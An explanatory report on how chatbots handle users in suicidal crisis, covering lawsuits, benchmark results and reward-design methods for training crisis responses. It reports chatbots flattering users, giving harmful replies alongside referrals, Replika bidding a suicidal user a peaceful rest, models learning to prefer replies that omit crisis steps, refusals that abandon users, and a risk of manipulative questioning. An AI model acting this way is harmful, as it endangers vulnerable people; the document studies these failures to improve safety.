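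The episode makes one part of the incentive argument more credible. Williams and colleagues had shown with simulated users that rewarding approval can teach a model to encourage harmful behaviour. OpenAI's experience shows that rewarding approval from real users can make a widely used chatbot noticeably more agreeable, and that a company can miss the change before release. However, a user's approval is not the same as a reduction in their distress, and OpenAI's explanation concerns flattery rather than suicide. The company could look for a connection by comparing how often the model took steps such as crisis referral before and after the update.

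### Long conversations, missed signals and product design

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. This explanation doesn't depend on rewards for approval. OpenAI said it was also studying how to make the safeguards work across separate conversations, so that a disclosure in one would still influence the next.

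Adam's and Alice's families describe much the same decline. The Raines also cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on refusing to give self-harm instructions with single prompts but 73.5 per cent in longer dialogues. Those tests don't cover steps for handling a crisis. Conversation length explains less in Mathias Habib's case if his father is right that a few conversations over three months changed his outlook. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" in three sessions alone.

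OpenAI doesn't say why its safety training weakens. The training may have included too few long conversations, in which case the length of training dialogues matters as well as the reward. The short conversations in PPDPP and RLVER wouldn't train a model to respond to the thousandth message from someone who has already rejected a hotline several times.

Missed detection accounts for some of the failures. OpenAI says that its classifiers, the programs that sort messages by risk, sometimes underestimate the severity of content and so fail to block a reply. The zero score for Adam's last photograph is an extreme example, if the Raines report it correctly. But better detection alone would not have brought in a human. OpenAI said in August 2025 that specially trained staff reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm other people, and could refer imminent threats to the police. It said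 it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

This was a product decision, and changing the reward would not have reversed it. Harry could have urged Sophie Rottenberg more skilfully to tell her father, but training could not have enabled it to contact him if OpenAI hadn't given it a way to.

The model's written rules may matter too. The Raines allege that from 2022 until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, they say, the company replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. They say another rule required the model to assume users had good intentions and forbade it to ask what they intended. If ChatGPT applied that rule to people who hinted at suicide, the rule would have discouraged it from screening them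 for suicide risk, regardless of how it was rewarded.

The old refusal was not necessarily safer. A chatbot that answers a suicidal teenager with "I can't answer that" takes none of the crisis steps, while a 988 counsellor is expected to stay with the person. Kristie Carrier's request for conversations to end automatically raises the same concern. It would stop the harmful replies, but it could also leave someone alone at a dangerous moment unless a human took over.

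Other design choices may have encouraged users to rely on the chatbot. The Raines point to its human-like expressions of empathy, its constant availability, and a memory feature that carried personal details from one conversation to the next. By their account, the memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", which could also have prompted more caution.

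A chatbot playing a role may also fail a suicidal user by staying in character when it should step out and name the danger. The clearest setting for this is Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. In a lawsuit described by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy alleges that he became addicted to the app, declined mentally and died by suicide within a year of first using it. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's free-speech protections required dismissal of the case.

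Rottenberg's log is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since Harry recommended 988 and a therapist while staying in the role. The role may have affected her more than it affected the model, because someone who has spent months confiding in a "therapist" could easily feel that she has already told one.

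## How well do current models handle a crisis?

In tests from 2026, most general assistants recognised that a user was in danger and avoided giving harmful information. They were less reliable at asking about suicide and offering the specific help the user needed. Companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, were much worse at recognising danger and referring users to help.

Earlier tests often checked whether a model would answer at all. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes a 2025 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of them directly answered the riskiest questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, but the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish the levels of risk in between. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) concluded that a model's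 crisis responses depend on how developers align and safeguard it, not just on its size or openness.

Whether a chatbot refuses to answer is a poor measure of crisis support. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that users may feel dismissed and become less willing to seek help if a chatbot withdraws from the conversation. Newer tests therefore score what the chatbot does for the user.

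### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models from ten developers on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

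Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, 6,901 in total. One criterion might require the reply to give the number of the 988 Lifeline. A language model drafted most of the lists from clinicians' notes. The clinicians reworded 88.5 per cent of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 of their own, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. The score is then:

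score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

In a shortened, invented example, a reply earns 18 points for giving the 988 number, 12 for acknowledging the user's pain, and 10 for suggesting a calming step. A reply that does everything except give the number scores 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent.

Three language models judge whether the final reply in each conversation meets each criterion, and the majority decides. In a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

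The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 per cent of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4 per cent and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2 per cent. Replies that clinicians had edited as good examples scored 98.7 per cent, but the clinicians could see the criteria and the models couldn't, so this isn't a fair human benchmark. The results varied greatly with the kind of criterion:

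| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it can't replace professional care | 8.3% | 84.6% |

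Models are good at avoiding harmful content but weaker at taking action, so a developer who checked only for harmful content would think the median model was almost perfect. The very low figure for disclaimers is less informative, because the drafting model had proposed a disclaimer criterion for every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it.

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3 per cent of them, the model missed at least one criterion for crisis resources. Even the strongest model missed at least one in 15.9 per cent of the crises it recognised.

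When models missed a criterion, they usually still offered help, but it was generic or incomplete. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model named a crisis line or emergency service in 77 per cent. The model offered no route to human help at any point in only 5.5 per cent, which is about 2 per cent of all the crises that models recognised. In a few others, the route was too weak for the danger, such as a general suggestion of support when the user needed someone there immediately.

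The scoring rule, which counts only the final reply, also accounts for some of it. In 21 per cent of the incomplete conversations with several messages, the model had suggested human help earlier but left it out of the final reply. A user who has already seen the 988 number may not need it again in every message, but a counsellor would usually return to it if the danger grew. The models showed little sign of adjusting in this way. Their average score was 70.5 per cent when users were thinking about suicide or self-harm, 70.0 per cent when they were planning it and 71.9 per cent when they were acting on it.

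A high score doesn't guarantee a helpful reply either. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Adjusting for length moves Muse Spark from first place to seventh, but this probably overcorrects, because a safety plan takes space. Sophie Rottenberg's mother suspected that ChatGPT's long list of advice was easy to ignore, yet DistressBench would probably have given it considerable credit. When Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians whether they would send particular replies to a user, the clinicians barely agreed, though they agree far more on whether a reply contains a particular element.

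### Asking about suicide

Unlike DistressBench, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) scores screening separately. The chatbot talks to a simulated user based on a profile developed under clinical guidance, and a judging model then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation.

To check the judge, Bentley and colleagues generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. They agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for these clinicians, although they all worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and had trained on the same scoring guide. The judge missed between 15 and 23 per cent of the ratings that the clinicians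 had placed in the most harmful category, depending on which model did the judging.

The judge found no serious failures to detect risk, but in 45 of the 90 conversations it found that the chatbot had seriously failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. Some of the simulated users weren't at risk, so the failure rate among those who needed the question was above 50%. The judge rated asking slightly more leniently than the clinicians did, so the figure is probably not exaggerated.

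The chatbots did no better at referral. The judge rated 50 conversations as serious failures to guide the user to human care, though it tended to rate this more harshly than the clinicians did. The most common problem, in 21 conversations, was failing to both suggest mental health care and encourage the user to turn to someone they trusted. In another 11, the chatbot gave no valid 24-hour crisis service. VERA-MH is strict, since a single serious omission is enough for the lowest rating.

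These three models are no longer the newest. According to Rein and colleagues, a later study ran VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models, and detection was again the strongest area. None scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. Referral scores were much lower than in DistressBench, probably in part because VERA-MH's scoring is stricter, but in both tests models recognised danger more reliably than they referred users to help.

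### Companion apps and general assistants

A company can add its own instructions and filters to a model, so a product may behave differently from the model underneath. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products through their public interfaces. The researchers, most of them at a Singaporean government agency, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. They compared the companion app Replika and three Character.AI characters with four general assistants: Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

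A language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, who were each thinking about suicide or planning it. GPT-5.4 judged every reply.

| Result | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the chatbot fully recognised the danger | 49.4% | 92.7% |
| Conversations with a crisis referral, user thinking about suicide | 5.4% | 82.9% |
| Conversations with a crisis referral, user planning suicide | 17.9% | 96.7% |
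| Harmful behaviours per conversation | 15.1 | 5.0 |

The averages hide large differences among the general assistants. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved harmfully five or more times in 10.0 per cent of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 16.7 per cent, and Gemini in 35.8 per cent. Grok did so in 82.5 per cent, even though it fully recognised the danger in 85 per cent. In one conversation, Grok referred a simulated girl to two crisis lines while telling her that she was allowed to wish she could vanish. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT similarly gave their son both referrals and harmful responses.

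A chatbot earned credit for screening only when the same reply also directed the user to a service, so we can't tell from the results how often a chatbot asked about suicide without referring the user. In one encouraging example, the simulated girl began by writing that everyone would be better off without her, which is almost exactly Maya's hint. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both asked her directly about hurting herself in their first reply. Liao and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it shows only that these models can recognize the hint.

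No score measures whether the reply names the danger either, but "full recognition" comes close, because it requires the reply to match the seriousness of what the user said. The three Character.AI characters met this standard in 62 to 88 per cent of conversations in which the user was thinking about suicide, but in only 17 to 28 per cent of those in which the user was planning it. When the simulated widow said she was about to act, Replika wished her a peaceful rest and said it would be there whenever she wanted to talk. A reward based on the user's mood at the end of the conversation could easily favour a reply like this.

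The exact percentages warrant caution. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful and protective behaviour, but Liao and colleagues don't report checking GPT-5.4's labels against human labels for the same conversations. One of the Character.AI characters was a deliberately hostile "Bully Cheerleader", although the "Therapist" had the highest share of conversations with repeated harm. Still, the contrast in referrals is so large that moderate labelling errors wouldn't remove it.

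The users in DistressBench, VERA-MH and the companion test were all invented. In *Beyond simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody knows how well small simulated tests represent real use. They compared such tests with an audit of more than 20,000 real conversations, but the chatbot in those conversations was made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work.

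Even 20 turns is short compared with the months of conversation that families describe in their lawsuits. Models in DistressBench scored lower when the user sent several messages (68.5 per cent) than when the user sent one (74.2 per cent), but the longer conversations may have been harder. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail. They recorded violations in 18, most often excessive agreement with a user in crisis. This shows that the model has a weakness, but not how often it fails with ordinary users, who don't set out to cause failures.

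### What happens between recognising risk and refusing

A model could recognise suicidal thoughts and then treat the message like a request for something dangerous, such as instructions to build a weapon. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 3,247 social media posts, including 1,504 from a Reddit forum for suicidal people. Eight models each wrote one reply to every post. A language model then judged whether each reply engaged with the person and whether it had any of 29 problems, such as ignoring distress or giving inaccurate information.

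Most of the eight models rarely refused. Two fairly small ones, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, refused often enough for Goel and colleagues to study their internal activity, the lists of numbers a model computes while it reads. They averaged this activity over harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a "refusal direction", a pattern that grows stronger as a model becomes more likely to refuse. None of the requests concerned suicide, but the pattern also predicted which suicidal posts the models would refuse.

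The researchers then removed the pattern while the models wrote new replies. Separately, they gave the unchanged models a label describing the themes in the post and a protocol, written with clinicians, for responding to someone in crisis. The table shows the results for Reddit posts. The sample includes every post that the model had originally refused to answer, so refusal rates are higher than normal.

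| Model and condition | Refused or avoided engaging | Named suicide or self-harm risk | Had at least one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unchanged | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, refusal pattern removed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, label and protocol | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal pattern removed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
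| Llama-3.1-8B, label and protocol | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

Removing the refusal pattern made the models talk to more people, but they named the danger less often and more of their replies had problems. Training that only makes a chatbot more willing to talk could have a similar effect. But the protocol reduced refusals and improved the replies. Restoring the refusal pattern in Phi-4-mini brought back some refusals but almost none of the other problems, so the protocol must have done more than suppress refusal.

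Telling the models about the danger wasn't enough to ensure suitable replies. When Llama-3.1-8B received only the label, its refusal rate across all the Reddit posts fell from 12.9 to 1.2 per cent, but the share of replies with problems rose from 55.5 to 71.8 per cent. Recognising risk, deciding whether to refuse and writing a suitable reply therefore seem to be partly separate processes. Goel and colleagues say their experiments don't isolate these processes or show how a model moves from one to another.

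The perfect scores for naming the risk came under a protocol that required the models to acknowledge what the person had disclosed. The scores therefore show that even small models can name the risk when a developer asks them to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

### Do the failures point to the training reward?

Rewarding a model for reducing distress could teach it to notice danger but not act on it, and current models behave roughly this way in the tests. In a further experiment, Rein and colleagues showed 22 models a reply of their own that had failed a criterion, alongside a clinician's reply that met it, and asked which was better. They later showed the models the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it.

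Criteria on which a model could correctly identify the better reply but didn't prefer it accounted for 85 per cent of the lost weight, while those on which it couldn't tell the replies apart accounted for only 4 per cent. The models' explanations defended the omission in 39.4 per cent of cases involving crisis resources, but in only 5.3 per cent of those involving compassion. So the models could mostly identify the missing steps but had learned to prefer replies without them.

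A reward could create such a preference, but so could the example conversations a model imitates or a developer's decision to keep replies short. Style also had some influence, since the models preferred the better-scoring reply 34.0 per cent of the time when another model wrote it, compared with 10.4 per cent when a clinician did. The experiment also compares finished replies, so it doesn't explain why a model left out the step when it was writing.

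The median model did worse on de-escalation than on crisis resources. This doesn't fit the incentive argument well, because de-escalation means offering steps that reduce distress, which a reward for reducing distress should encourage. Either these models had little training with such a reward, or their training rewarded sympathetic words more than practical calming steps.

Companion apps match the predicted pattern more closely, because they often listen without judgement but seldom refer users to help. But Liao and colleagues say their data can't separate the effects of training from those of instructions and product design. A reward for keeping users talking could also explain why Replika told the widow it would be there whenever she wanted to chat. None of these tests reports how developers rewarded each model, so comparing products can't show whether rewarding reduced distress causes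 the pattern.

Some failures have a different cause, which changing the model's reward would not fix. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 ended 7.5 per cent of attempts with an empty reply. Many of these conversations went blank at the same point in all three runs, and Rein and colleagues attribute the empty replies to a filter outside the model. They can't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model. The final reply was blank in 34.2 per cent of attempts at conversations with an escalating user, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning suicide.

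## How could the reward be changed?

The most direct change is a safety penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward when the chatbot leaves out a required crisis step. A developer can add one without altering the rest of a distress-reduction reward, but the penalty may have to be surprisingly large.

### How large a safety penalty must be

Suppose that asking about suicide lowers every user's final score by 0.10, as it did in the example where the question shook Maya. Of the users who drop a hint like hers, 5 per cent are at high risk, and the chatbot can't tell which ones until it asks. A checking model reads each finished conversation and catches 80 per cent of the cases in which the chatbot failed to ask a high-risk user. A chatbot that never asks then incurs the penalty in 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, of these conversations. Asking pays better only when

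0.04 × penalty > 0.10

which means that the penalty must exceed 0.10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 2.5. RLVER's entire reward runs from 0 to 1, so one caught omission would have to cost two and a half times what a perfect conversation earns. With the same KL penalty as before (β = 0.05) and a chatbot that starts by asking half the time, ideal training gives these results:

| Safety penalty | New share of asking |
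|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 1.0 | 23% |
| 2.5 | 50% |
| 5.0 | 88% |

A developer who chose 1.0 to cancel out a perfect score would still get a chatbot that asked less than half as often as before.

Most of the difficulty comes from uncertainty about each user's risk level. If the chatbot were given that level in advance, as CoPoLLM's planner was, any penalty above 0.10 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 would be enough for high-risk users. A developer can also change the mix of users in training. If half the users who gave hints were at high risk, the penalty would need to exceed only 0.25, but the chatbot would then learn to treat such hints as far more dangerous than they usually are.

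The developer knows which simulated users are at risk, so the checker only has to judge whether the chatbot asked. In real conversations, the checker also has to work out who was in danger. If it wrongly penalises 5 per cent of the conversations in which the chatbot doesn't ask a low-risk user, the required penalty falls to about 1.1, but more than half of the penalties come from conversations with people who weren't in danger.

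The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of making a penalty larger. Google DeepMind and others use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs several conversations from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each conversation's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose the chatbot asks in half of each group's conversations. With a user who is merely sad, asking scores 0.60 and reassurance 0.70, which GRPO converts to −1 and +1. With a high-risk user and a penalty of 2.5, asking scores 0.60 and reassurance −1.80, which become +1 and −1. A penalty of 25 would also produce +1 and −1.

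Nineteen sad users would therefore outweigh one high-risk user, however large the penalty. Real scores also vary for many other reasons, which obscures the 0.10 gap and weakens the sad users' effect on training. Still, a developer who uses this algorithm can't assume that doubling the penalty doubles its effect, and adding high-risk users to the training may work better.

### Rewarding replies that follow written rules

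A safety penalty needs a reliable checker and a sensible weight. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI approached both problems. They broke a written policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it apologises, refuses or judges the user. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the training program adds the results to an ordinary helpfulness score:

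total reward = helpfulness + *w*₁ × P(statement 1) + *w*₂ × P(statement 2) + …

To choose the weights, the researchers had a model write replies of known quality, from ideal to unacceptable, then fitted the weights so that better replies would receive a higher total reward. A developer could do the same for crisis steps by writing soothing replies that avoid mentioning suicide and good replies that raise it, then adjusting the weights until the good ones scored higher. This is safer than guessing a penalty because it accounts for how much higher the soothing replies score on the rest of the reward.

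The method depends on how accurate the grading model is. On replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grading model judged 43.8 per cent of statements correctly and the largest 93.6 per cent. The model trained with this method scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the gain over no safety training was small on this measure.

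One reason for writing explicit rules was that, in an OpenAI experiment, some of the people ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. With written rules, a developer can specify a service that operates where the user lives.

The rules must also describe the right behaviour, and OpenAI's 2024 rules were a poor model for crisis support. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* puts requests for self-harm instructions and admissions of self-harm in the same category. In both cases, the ideal reply is a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the user's emotional state but declines the request. That suits someone asking about methods, but someone who admits to self-harm may not have requested anything that the chatbot needs to decline. A counsellor would ask what had happened and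 whether the person was safe, whereas a model could follow the definition without asking either question or taking any other crisis step.

For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completion" training, which drops the strict choice between complying and refusing. The company reports that the resulting models' unsafe replies are less severe than those of models trained to refuse. This is an improvement for harmful content, but the comparison doesn't measure whether replies leave out crisis steps.

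Anthropic said in December 2025 that it rewards Claude during training for appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm. It determines what is appropriate from people's preferences between replies and from data it generates based on its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should do in sensitive conversations.

Besides refusal, Anthropic tests whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing in conversations of several turns. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56 per cent of these tests, and the newer Opus 4.5 in 86 per cent. In a harder test, the models had to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, and the score rose from 36 to 91 per cent. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual instructions to Claude, so the gains come from the models themselves. The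 tests don't show whether the reward caused the gains, because Anthropic doesn't publish the reward or compare models trained with and without it.

### Google DeepMind's psychiatric intake model

Google DeepMind published a much fuller account in October 2026. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* describes a model that interviews a patient, suggests diagnoses and recommends how urgently the patient needs care. The researchers started from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and trained it with GRPO on simulated patients. The reward is

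reward = 3 × clinical score − largest critical penalty − largest adversarial penalty − errors

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1 and covers diagnosis, treatment, history-taking, communication and notes. Diagnosis and management make up about half of it, so the model can't earn a high score through warmth alone. Errors include failing to end the interview and taking too long. The other penalties are:

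| Group | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Recommending an unsafe treatment | 3.0 |
| Critical | Inventing facts, settling on a diagnosis too early, or giving a treatment plan too early | 2.0 each |
| Adversarial | Missing a warning sign (a "red flag") | 2.0 |
| Adversarial | Agreeing to an inappropriate request | 2.0 |
| Adversarial | Missing a critical question | 1.5 |
| Adversarial | Under-triage | 1.5 |

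Only the largest penalty in each group counts, so that the model isn't penalized repeatedly for related failures. But this means a second failure in the same group can go unpenalized. Suppose the model misses Maya's hint and then recommends a routine appointment. It loses 2.0 for the missed warning sign and nothing more for the under-triage. Only the clinical score, which covers urgency and safety planning, still rewards sending her to urgent care.

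The simulated patients are more useful for teaching crisis steps than RLVER's because some of them conceal information. Each patient has a hidden mood and a hidden level of candour, such as truthful, withholding or downplaying. After each of the interviewer's messages, the simulator assesses how well the interviewer handled the conversation, updates the patient's mood and candour, and then generates a reply. A patient can therefore deny something when asked abruptly but admit it when asked the same question a few messages later.

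The model can then earn more reward through good timing. Suppose it asks Maya about suicide in its first message, she says no, and it recommends a routine appointment. With a clinical score of 0.5 and the penalty for under-triage, the reward is 3 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. If the model first asks about her job and her evening, she may answer the same question honestly. It then sends her to urgent care, gets a clinical score of 0.6, and earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. These scores are invented, but the researchers illustrate their method with a similar contrast. The model also loses no reward for a longer interview until the thirtieth turn, whereas PPDPP's planner loses reward for each additional exchange.

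The researchers tested the model on 256 adversarial cases, in which patients hid crises, invented symptoms or refused care, and on 127 ordinary intake interviews:

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, adversarial cases | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed warning signs, adversarial cases | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| At least one critical question omitted, ordinary intakes | 96.9% | 60.6% |

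The 60.6 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks because it counts an interview as a failure if the model skips any topic on a long diagnostic checklist, even one that may have nothing to do with suicide. Missed warning signs are closer to a failure to ask about danger, and they were far less common. The remaining under-triage, which mostly involved patients who hid a crisis behind physical complaints, is more worrying.

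Both versions of the model had the same instructions, which included escalating acute risk, but before training the model still under-triaged nearly a third of the adversarial cases. Training clearly helped, but we don't know how much the penalties contributed because the researchers didn't train a version without them. The clinical score, the guarded patients and the practice itself could each have reduced the failures.

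Psychiatrists' ratings suggest that a safety-conscious reward need not make a model cold. In 120 text interviews, psychiatrists played the patients without knowing which version of the model they were talking to. They rated the trained model's empathy at 3.39 out of 5, compared with 2.89 for the original, and the trained model also met more items on a checklist of good communication. But the reward also covered communication, so a developer who added only the penalties might not get the same result.

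The trained model also took a median of 60 turns in these interviews, compared with 8 for the original. Thoroughness may suit an intake interview, but 988's guide recommends asking about suicide within five to seven text messages. A support chatbot that had learned to build trust first could ask too late. The researchers also warn that a model rewarded for overcoming a patient's guardedness might find manipulative ways to do it.

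### Capping missed crisis steps

A fixed penalty sets a price for each omission, and the model can still choose to pay it. Constrained optimisation lets the developer set the acceptable rate of omissions instead:

maximise average relief, subject to average missed crisis steps ≤ *d*

The training program turns this into a reward with an adjustable penalty, λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

objective = average relief − λ × (average missed steps − *d*)

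After each round of training, the program counts the missed steps and updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + η × (average missed steps − *d*)

Here η is a small number that controls how quickly λ adjusts, and the program normally stops λ from falling below zero. If the chatbot misses more steps than the cap allows, λ rises and the penalty for each omission grows. If it misses fewer, λ falls and relief counts for more.

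Suppose the users are the same and the cap on caught omissions is 1 per cent of conversations. A chatbot that asks half the time would have omissions caught in 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2 per cent, of conversations. This is above the cap, so the penalty λ rises. Under ideal training with β = 0.05, λ settles near 3.9 without the developer having to work it out, and the chatbot asks 75 per cent of the time.

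Even with a cap of 1 per cent, the chatbot fails to put the question to a quarter of the high-risk users in this example. They make up only 5 per cent of all users, so these omissions have little effect on the average. A developer should instead cap the share of high-risk users whom the chatbot fails to ask. For the chatbot to ask 95 per cent of them in this example, λ would have to rise to about 6.2.

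Keerthana and Gupta (2025) propose this kind of constraint for behavioural health apps in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward combines engagement with emotional suitability and subtracts a penalty for safety violations, while a separate cap limits emotional and ethical harm. They describe a simulation that could compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, but report no results.

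Their definition of harm would also need to change for crisis support. They suggest that the cap could limit user distress as well as clinically unsafe actions. If a question about suicide upset people, their distress would count toward the cap and λ would rise, discouraging the question the developer wanted to protect. The cap should count missing crisis steps but not temporary distress.

The nearest experimental test concerns general practice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, built a simulation from 2,428 real patient records, in which a model questions the patient, orders tests, and either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO and with a constrained version:

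| Result | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a necessary referral | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Made an unnecessary referral | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnosis | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |

The constraint improved every result slightly compared with ordinary GRPO, but the model still missed more than four fifths of the necessary referrals. Of the 201 test patients who needed a referral, the constrained model missed 165 and the ordinary model missed 168, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

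The constrained version addresses the problem with standard GRPO's division. It standardises the reward and the safety cost separately, then multiplies the cost by λ, so raising λ still gives the cost more influence. However, Chen and colleagues capped λ at 6 to keep training stable. Once λ reaches its cap, it acts like a fixed penalty, and training can again favour missing referrals despite that penalty. They say their method doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its limits.

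*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) identifies another weakness of adjustable multipliers. Their mathematical guarantee applies to an average over many versions of the model. During training, λ may rise and fall, so that one version asks too rarely and the next asks too often. Together they meet the cap, but a developer releases only one of them, and averaging the parameters of large models isn't practical. The paper proposes a fixed multiplier with a penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit:

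objective = average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

With a large enough λ, the best model under this rule can exceed the limit only by a small, known amount. That guarantee also applies to an average over replies, so a chatbot could satisfy it and still fail Maya if it asked enough other people.

### Putting safety before relief

A developer could instead switch off the distress term in high-risk states, so that upsetting a suicidal user costs nothing. In the running example, it matters a great deal which conversations count as high-risk. One option is to use the simulated user's hidden profile and switch the term off only for the 5 per cent who are really in danger. Another is to switch it off after every worrying hint, since any of those users may be in danger:

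| Distress term switched off for | Reward for asking those users | New share of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Users at high risk | None | 13% |
| Users at high risk | 1.0 | 29% |
| Everyone who drops a hint | None | 50% |
| Everyone who drops a hint | 0.10 | 88% |

The narrow switch barely helps, because the chatbot can't identify which users are at high risk and training on the other 95 per cent still rewards reassurance. The broader switch removes the pressure against asking, and a small reward is then enough to encourage it. The obvious drawback is that the reward no longer favours kindness when the user may need it most.

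Ranking safety first avoids that drawback. The training program first compares two replies by whether they contain the required crisis step, and compares their relief scores only if both or neither do. Maya's chatbot would have to ask about suicide, but it would still score higher for asking gently. If relief is scored between 0 and 1, a developer can produce this ranking by adding a bonus larger than 1 for the crisis step. Like the switch, the bonus would have to apply after every hint, or the chatbot would again learn mainly from users who aren't at risk.

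CoPoLLM comes close to such a ranking, because its reward for crisis intervention in high-risk cases is far higher than its reward for anything else. Zhong and colleagues report that the trained planner gave crisis intervention the highest value in 90.8 per cent of high-risk cases, so a ranking in the reward doesn't guarantee the same ranking in the trained model, even when the input states the risk. A strict ranking could also teach a chatbot to recite a hotline number and move on, if that were all the checker required.

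The model also needs a crisis option to choose, because no reward can teach it to select one it doesn't have. *DeepSAGE* (2026) describes a counselling system whose planner selects from a fixed list of intentions. Like PPDPP's eight strategies, the list contains no crisis interventions. When the system's developers gave it high-risk messages, it could only pick the nearest ordinary intention. They propose adding referral to crisis resources and escalation to a human.

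Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a switch based on the user's emotional state. They argue that chatbots too readily echo young people's anxieties, and that people who rate replies reward this because it looks kind. In their design, a classifier detects strong emotion and changes the chatbot's instructions, while a training penalty discourages emotional mirroring:

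reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, emotional similarity − 0.3)

A sentiment model measures the similarity between the user's message and the reply, and the penalty applies only when that similarity exceeds 0.3. The proposal is theoretical, and Jiao and colleagues don't test it.

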